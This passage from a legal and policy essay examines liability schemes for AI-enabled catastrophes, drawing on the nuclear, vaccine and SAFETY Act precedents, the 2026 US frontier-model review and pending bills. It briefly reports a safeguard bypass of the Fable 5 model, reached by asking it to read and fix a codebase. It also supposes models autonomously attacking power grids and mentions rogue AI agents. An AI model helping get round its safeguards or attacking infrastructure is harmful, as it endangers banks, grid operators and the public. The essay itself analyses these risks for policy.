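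The worst test so far was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million, including living expenses for families who had left the area, and the other operators did not have to contribute. The Commission did not declare an extraordinary occurrence. About 2,000 people later sued over cancers and other illnesses. Although there was a fund to pay claims, courts rejected the ten test cases because the claimants could not prove that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses.

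A careless operator contributes as much per reactor to the pool as a careful one, so the pool gives it little reason to improve. Other pressures matter more. A serious accident destroys the operator's own plant, and federal inspectors can shut down a dangerous reactor before an accident happens. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, since each would have to help pay for an accident anywhere in the country. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

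### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, security companies worried that a failed scanner or alarm could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for one of two levels of protection from lawsuits over terrorist attacks.

A company with a designation must carry the amount of insurance the department sets, and its liability cannot exceed that amount. Victims can sue only the company, not its customers or suppliers, and cannot claim punitive damages. A company with a certification, which requires a further review of the product's safety and performance, can usually have the case dismissed unless the victims prove that it committed fraud or wilful misconduct in giving information to the department. The government does not take over the liability under either arrangement, so any loss above the insurance stays with the victims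 or their own insurers.

The protection applies only if the secretary of homeland security declares that the event was an act of terrorism. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had a certification, and sued more than 1,000 victims to get a court to confirm this. The secretary had made no declaration, and MGM settled for up to $800 million before any judge decided the question.

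A company with a certification has less to fear from an ordinary mistake in its product, although it still has to satisfy customers and may want to renew its protection. But it has a strong reason to be honest with the department, because it could lose the defence if it commits fraud. A developer that had to hand over its memo about a weak filter to get this protection would be less likely to hide it.

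The SAFETY Act can cover cybersecurity products, and the Department of Homeland Security certified some of FireEye's in 2015. A developer might therefore get protection for a model it sells to power companies to detect intruders, but would not get it for a model that criminals used as the weapon, because the Act covers technology used to prevent, resist or recover from an attack.

Government approval can also leave nobody liable, even without a special statute. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash in 1983 because he could not open the escape hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set out a defence for manufacturers of military equipment. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about. Another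 rule prevents service members and their families from suing the government over such deaths. A developer that built a model to the Pentagon's specifications might use the same defence, and its private warnings to officials would support it.

### Proposals for frontier AI

Anthropic's statement that insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophe makes the nuclear model look attractive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes compulsory insurance for the few largest developers, limited to catastrophic risks. He would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also forbid a developer to rely only on a captive, an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research.

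Trout mainly argues that the insurer would have a reason to prevent disasters. It could inspect developers, charge riskier ones more and refuse to insure those that ignored its safety conditions. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because competitors would benefit too. In an earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argued that developers should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes. Developers' warnings would then matter much less in court, as under other forms of strict liability.

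A cap on liability can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a $50 million safety programme would cut the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent.

- expected loss avoided by society: 0.1% × $200 billion = $200 million
- saving to a developer whose liability stops at $16 billion: 0.1% × $16 billion = $16 million
- saving to a developer with no cap but only $40 billion in assets: 0.1% × $40 billion = $40 million

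The programme is clearly worth its cost, but neither developer would save enough to pay for it. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, and the cap makes this problem worse. Insurance premiums would not solve it, since an insurer has no reason to charge for losses above the limit of its policy. A regulator would still have to require the programme.

Sharing the cost equally further weakens a developer's incentive to run the programme. If five developers split the $16 billion, the careless one pays $3.2 billion and the programme saves it only $3.2 million. Benjamin Gil Friedman's plan for "shared residual liability", one of several market-based proposals that Trout cites, would avoid some of this problem. The other developers would pay only for the part of a catastrophic loss that the responsible company could not afford. This would give them a reason to monitor that company, though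 competitors may be unwilling to show one another their models, and close cooperation could lead to antitrust suits.

The comparison with nuclear power has other weaknesses. The AI model used in an attack can be harder to identify than a reactor that has melted down. A nuclear operator also loses an expensive plant in an accident, whereas a developer could still have a working model after an attack on someone else's power grid. Insurers have little experience from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Trout discusses this objection and the worry that compulsory insurance might replace regulation.

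Sceptics also doubt that insurers make companies safer. Trout cites work by two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, which describes insurers underpricing policies to win customers and even encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information. An AI insurer that gave similar advice would discourage the warnings that banks and power companies need. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, which would not have to compete on price. That insurer would still have an interest in keeping damaging memos out of court.

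Another proposal, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, resembles the SAFETY Act. Private bodies supervised by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This could persuade companies to accept outside checks that they now resist. But the hypothetical attack on the bank and the grid operator was misuse by a customer, so the protection would remove the claims that matter most to such victims. Without a compensation fund, they would bear the loss themselves.

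The next table shows how the existing schemes would apply to AI if Congress copied each one with its current limits and victims could prove which model caused the harm.

| Scheme | Grid operator loses $40 million of transformers | Catastrophe costing $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu Act, extended to property | The government pays, then recovers the money from a negligent developer | The government pays and recovers only what the developer can afford |
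| PREP Act | Nothing, because the fund compensates people for injuries | People with serious injuries apply to the fund |
| Price-Anderson Act | The developer's insurer pays | The fund pays about $16 billion and Congress decides about the rest |
| SAFETY Act, designation | The developer pays, up to its required insurance | The same limit applies |
| SAFETY Act, certification | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

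Only the swine flu arrangement would make the government bear all of the largest loss, and it is the hardest to justify for an ordinary commercial release. The government had asked for the vaccine, paid for it and urged people to take it, and the manufacturers had given up their profit. A developer that sells a model for its own benefit has a much weaker claim to taxpayer protection, unless officials asked it to release the model for a public purpose such as repairing flaws in the power grid.

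## The 2026 US review of frontier models, and bills that would change who is liable

For swine flu and nuclear power, Congress passed statutes that settled who would pay. No such statute covers the US government's 2026 reviews of frontier models. The reviews rest on a presidential order, an export-control action against Anthropic and a series of requests to developers. A company that has gone through a review might still hope to use it in court. Several bills would give developers clearer protection, and others would expose them to more lawsuits.

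### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers:

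- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose those partners, so that critical infrastructure benefits early

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

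The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government "or any other person". So a power company could not sue a developer under the order for skipping the review, and a developer could not claim protection from lawsuits for taking part.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Ten days later, Anthropic received a government directive under the export-control laws. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

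According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had worked with the government to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. It objected that recalling a model over such a narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

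The government lifted its controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 in late June. The department withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Steptoe also says the department's own AI laboratory tested the new safety filter. The German broadcaster DW reports that a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lists a promise by Anthropic to detect and address security risks among the conditions.

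Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded the officials.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

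In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had started to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. That statement contradicts Lutnick's description of Fable 5, and each account would help a different side in a lawsuit.

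Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and went through it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, which outsiders cannot download. The framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capability or a national security risk. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. The government also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they will release. Submitting such a version would help a developer in court, because a test of an early version proves little about the model an attacker later used.

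According to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the hacking tests and the threshold for covering a model are classified, but the framework is not, and the government has chosen to withhold it. An official told the site that the government need not broadcast information "just because things are unclassified". Only participating companies will see the details, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it.

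### Why critics call this licensing

Critics on the left and the right describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system but thinks the steps together did. It argues that no developer could treat a government request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) also judged that the export controls had in effect created such a regime.

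The libertarian criticism is in some ways harsher. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, dislikes the FDA's drug approval process but thinks a company is better off under it. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and the company can challenge the result. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, with no published standard for what would make Fable safe enough.

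The administration can cite the order's wording, and the companies did agree to its requests. Just Security, a legal commentary site, argues that the order could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit, because it invoked no statute that would allow one and courts would quickly have stopped it. The critics seem right about the pressure on developers, but their argument concerns how much power officials have, whereas a court deciding an injury claim would look at what federal law required. A developer may therefore get very little of the protection that a licence can bring, despite bearing most of the burdens.

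### What a developer could plead after a review

A preemption defense would probably fail. The Supreme Court held in *Albrecht* that only agency action with the force of law can preempt a state claim. A voluntary test does not have that force, even though Lutnick used the word "approve."

The export controls are different because Congress authorised them, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But they would help Anthropic only against a claim that it should have done something they prohibited. A hospital might sue because it was using Fable 5 to repair its network on 12 June, lost access that evening and suffered a break-in overnight. Anthropic would have a good defence if the hospital's engineer was a foreign national, because federal law then prohibited the service. If the engineer was American, it would have to explain why it could not keep serving citizens. The controls would not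 help against a claim that releasing Fable in July was careless, because lifting them allowed the release but no federal rule required it.

The review would be more useful as evidence that a developer took care, because a developer that let officials attack its safeguards and strengthened them before release did more than one that skipped the review. If most competitors take part, a developer that doesn't may look careless even though the review is voluntary.

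The withdrawal of the export controls is weaker evidence than a test of the safeguards, because Lutnick based it on the models' "diversion risks". In export law, diversion means a product reaching a destination or user it should not. An Ohio criminal using Fable against an Ohio bank is a different risk, and the announcement does not show that anyone assessed it.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026), who writes for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, doubts that officials can certify a model as safe when its own developer cannot predict or eliminate its failures. He concludes that a certificate gives "at most a false sense of security". A claimant's expert might borrow this argument. Lyons would rely largely on litigation instead, with industry standards developing from the cases. This assumes that victims can sue, but a bank that lost only money often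 could not, however careless the developer had been.

The developer would also need to get the review admitted as evidence. If it offers Lutnick's post to prove that Fable was safe, the post is hearsay. Rule 803(8) makes an exception in civil cases for factual findings from an official investigation, unless there is reason to distrust them. A laboratory's test report fits that exception much better than a cabinet secretary's post. But public reports may become scarce under a directive, described by Gizmodo, that restricts what the Commerce Department's testing unit publishes about models.

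Classified test results may be unavailable in a lawsuit between private parties, because the federal government can keep military and intelligence secrets out of the case and neither party can override it. Usually the case continues without the evidence, so a developer might be unable to show the jury its best test results. But a court can also dismiss the case. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the family of a sailor killed aboard the USS *Stark*, because the family could not prove that the ship's defensive weapons were defective without revealing secrets. If proving that a filter was badly designed required the government's hacking tests, a developer might escape liability in the same way, whatever the tests had found. Judges try hard to avoid this result, and the claimant's own experts could often test the filter instead.

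### Whether the government's knowledge protects the company

A developer might argue that it told the government about the danger and that officials let the release go ahead. This is a weak defense to a claim for compensation, because under section 452 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone else's failure to prevent a harm does not normally excuse the company whose negligence threatened it.

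The rule has an exception for cases where the duty to prevent the harm has passed to the other party. The developer would have its best chance of using this exception in a case involving the trusted partners. Suppose officials insisted on giving early access to a contractor that the developer considered insecure, and criminals stole the contractor's login. The developer could fairly say that officials made that choice, but it would still have to explain why nobody noticed the criminals using the account.

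Like formal approval, disclosure to officials would help a developer more against punitive damages than against compensation. The government's knowledge could also reduce compensation in states that let jurors assign fault to someone the claimant cannot sue. In the hypothetical attack that burnt out $40 million of transformers, the jury put 30 per cent of the blame on the developer. If the developer persuaded the jury to shift 10 of those percentage points to the federal agency, and each defendant paid only its own share, the grid operator would recover $4 million less, because the agency would probably be immune.

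Telling the government about a model's risks can also expose a developer's legal advice. Companies can normally withhold confidential legal advice from their opponents, but in 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company gives up this protection when it voluntarily shows the advice to the government. A developer that sends officials its lawyers' analysis of a weak filter should expect a claimant to ask for it. Sending the engineers' test results is safer, because a claimant could probably obtain those anyway.

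### An official objection as notice

A claimant could use an official's objection to prove that the developer knew of a danger. The hearsay rule would not exclude the objection, because the claimant would be using it to prove that the developer had received it, not that the official was right.

The directive of 12 June would be weak evidence for a plaintiff. It gave no details, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The report describing the bypass would be stronger evidence, at least for someone harmed by the same method. After 1 July, the company could tell a jury that it had received an objection, built a new filter and satisfied the official who objected.

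An objection that a company ignored would be far more damaging. Suppose officials tell a developer that its filter fails to stop attacks on grid software, and the developer releases the model days later. The company could not dismiss the warning as one employee's opinion, as it might an internal memo. Because the framework is voluntary, it also could not say that the government had failed to stop the release.

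But officials can be wrong or have other motives. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about a military contract. Anthropic could use that history to question an official's objection. Fox Business' coverage also links to a report that the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls. A judge would have good reason to exclude that accusation, because the jury would have to decide whether Anthropic was reckless if a claimant sought punitive damages.

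The promises Anthropic made in June may matter more than the objection. Victims probably could not enforce an agreement between the company and the Commerce Department, but they could still ask why Anthropic had not reported the account used to attack them after promising to report malicious use.

### What the bills would change

Only a legislature can reliably protect developers from liability or remove the obstacles that victims now face. The following proposals, none of which is law, differ mainly in what they would require of developers.

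| Proposal | What the developer must do | What follows | Effect of a published warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Congress, 2025) | Publish documentation, including known failures | Immunity when a professional's use of AI harms a client | Helps, as a condition of immunity |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Publish a safety protocol and reports, and avoid recklessness | No liability for the largest disasters | Helps, as a condition of immunity |
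| SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | Obtain a certificate from an approved private body | A defence to injury and property claims | Helps if the certifier knew of the danger |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Nothing specific | States could not penalise developers for other people's crimes | Little effect on claims it blocks |
| AI LEAD Act (Congress, 2025) | Design with reasonable care and warn of risks | A federal right to sue developers | Helps on failure to warn, may hurt on design |
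| Senators' push (30 September 2026) | Prevent misuse | Civil and criminal liability | Probably hurts, as proof of knowledge |

### Immunity in exchange for documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It concerns professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI in their work for clients. A developer would be immune from claims over the AI's errors if it published a model card, which is similar to a system card, and the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses, and update its documents within 30 days of finding a new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

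The RISE Act would not protect a developer whose model helped a criminal attack a power grid, because the criminal is not a professional serving a client. It could protect the developer if an outside engineer used a model to calculate the settings for a grid operator's safety switches, the model got them wrong and a transformer burned out. If the developer had documented that weakness, the operator could sue only the engineer. The developer would lose its immunity if it had known about the weakness for two months and published nothing, which gives companies a clearer reason to publish what they know than the other proposals do.

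Illinois Senate Bill 3444, by Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, would give developers much broader protection. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The developer of such a model would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had published a safety protocol and transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

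Oddly, the threshold can protect a developer because its model did more damage. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer releases a model that attacks a grid by itself. If the model destroys $900 million of equipment, the owners could sue for negligence, but if it destroys $1.1 billion, they could recover nothing from the developer. Judge Meyer made a similar complaint about the New York blackout rulings, which reduced a company's responsibility as the number of victims grew.

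The bill's definition of a critical harm mainly covers weapons of mass destruction and models that act, without meaningful human direction, in ways that would be crimes. A blackout that a criminal planned and directed with a model's help does not clearly fit either description, so the developer might still face an ordinary negligence claim.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. A developer could also qualify for immunity by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Such an agreement would give a voluntary federal review legal value in Illinois that it lacks under federal law. The public report would help the company obtain immunity, but an internal memo showing that managers knew the report was wrong could help a victim prove recklessness and defeat that immunity.

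### Certification by private bodies

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, is much like Dean Ball's proposal. In the 2025 version, the state attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use certification as a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if its model was certified when the harm occurred. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, backed the bill.

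As with a regulator, a warning would be most valuable if the developer gave it to the certifier. If the certifier then required a better filter, the record would show that the system had worked.

The main danger is that developers would choose lenient certifiers, particularly if the certifiers depend on developers' fees. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval, but probably only after something had gone wrong. Like Ball's plan, the bill has no fund to compensate victims who lose their claims.

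Google wants a similar body at the national level, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) describes this plan in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* but doesn't mention any legal protection for companies that pass.

### The White House plan on misuse by third parties

In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to work with Congress on a law that would displace some state AI laws, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026. One is that states should not be able to penalise AI developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. The recommendations would let states keep their general laws, including those against fraud.

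A bill based on this framework would have to settle whether damages are a penalty. Negligence is a general law, and compensation is not usually a punishment, so a grid operator could argue that its negligence claim survives. The developer would cite *Riegel*, in which the Supreme Court treated a jury's award as a state requirement. If Congress wanted to end these suits, it would be wise to say so directly in the bill.

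In 2005 Congress passed a statute that bars most suits against gun manufacturers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The statute makes an exception when a manufacturer knowingly broke a law on sales or marketing and the violation caused the harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute barred a suit by Mexico, which alleged that American manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers. The court found that this did not amount to helping the dealers break the law.

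If Congress copied that statute for AI, a general warning that criminals might use a model would be of little use to victims, who would need evidence that the developer had knowingly broken a specific rule. A misleading safety report might provide that evidence if the exception covered the law banning such reports.

### Bills that would make it easier to sue

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Two weeks earlier, Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia had testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product. State attorneys general could also sue, and states could keep their own stronger laws.

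Two of the bill's provisions could help victims of a cyberattack. The first counts financial injury as harm, which could let victims avoid the economic loss rule. That would help a bank only if courts allowed companies as well as individuals to use the Act. The second would restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A customer in Delta's position would then have less reason to prove gross negligence, because the contract might not cap its damages.

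Under the bill, a developer's warning would have the same mixed effect as it does in product liability cases today. The bill would not reward a company for publishing more than its competitors, so it is less attractive than the RISE Act to people worried about secrecy.

On 30 September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more reason to fight attacks by rogue AI agents. Criminal liability would make a company's knowledge especially important, because serious crimes usually require proof of what the defendant knew or intended. Employees who might face prosecution would have a strong reason to put less in writing. The senators could reduce that problem by making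 prompt reporting to the government a defence.

Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would restrict AI companies by requiring parental controls, but Hashim's *Government control of AI has begun* criticises its "massive" exemptions, including limits on developers' liability.

### The companies' positions and the next Congress

The largest developers disagree about how much state law should remain in force. OpenAI reportedly wants Congress to replace the states' separate rules with one national standard. Anthropic wants mandatory tests and independent assessments, and opposes displacing state safety laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong. It has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

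The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027, and any federal bill that has not passed by then lapses, so supporters of a federal law may have to introduce a new bill. The Illinois legislature also begins a new session that month, and California's last session ended on 30 November.

The Center for American Progress wants the next Congress to hold hearings if the current one will not, and names two more bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to regulate the most powerful models. It also wants limits on the president's power to restrict a model, including review by the courts. Londoño, who shares few of its views on regulation, also asks Congress for clear criteria and legal checks. Such a statute would make the review of frontier models fairer to developers. Unless it also covered injury suits, courts would still have to decide case by case whether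 a developer that passed the review could be sued.
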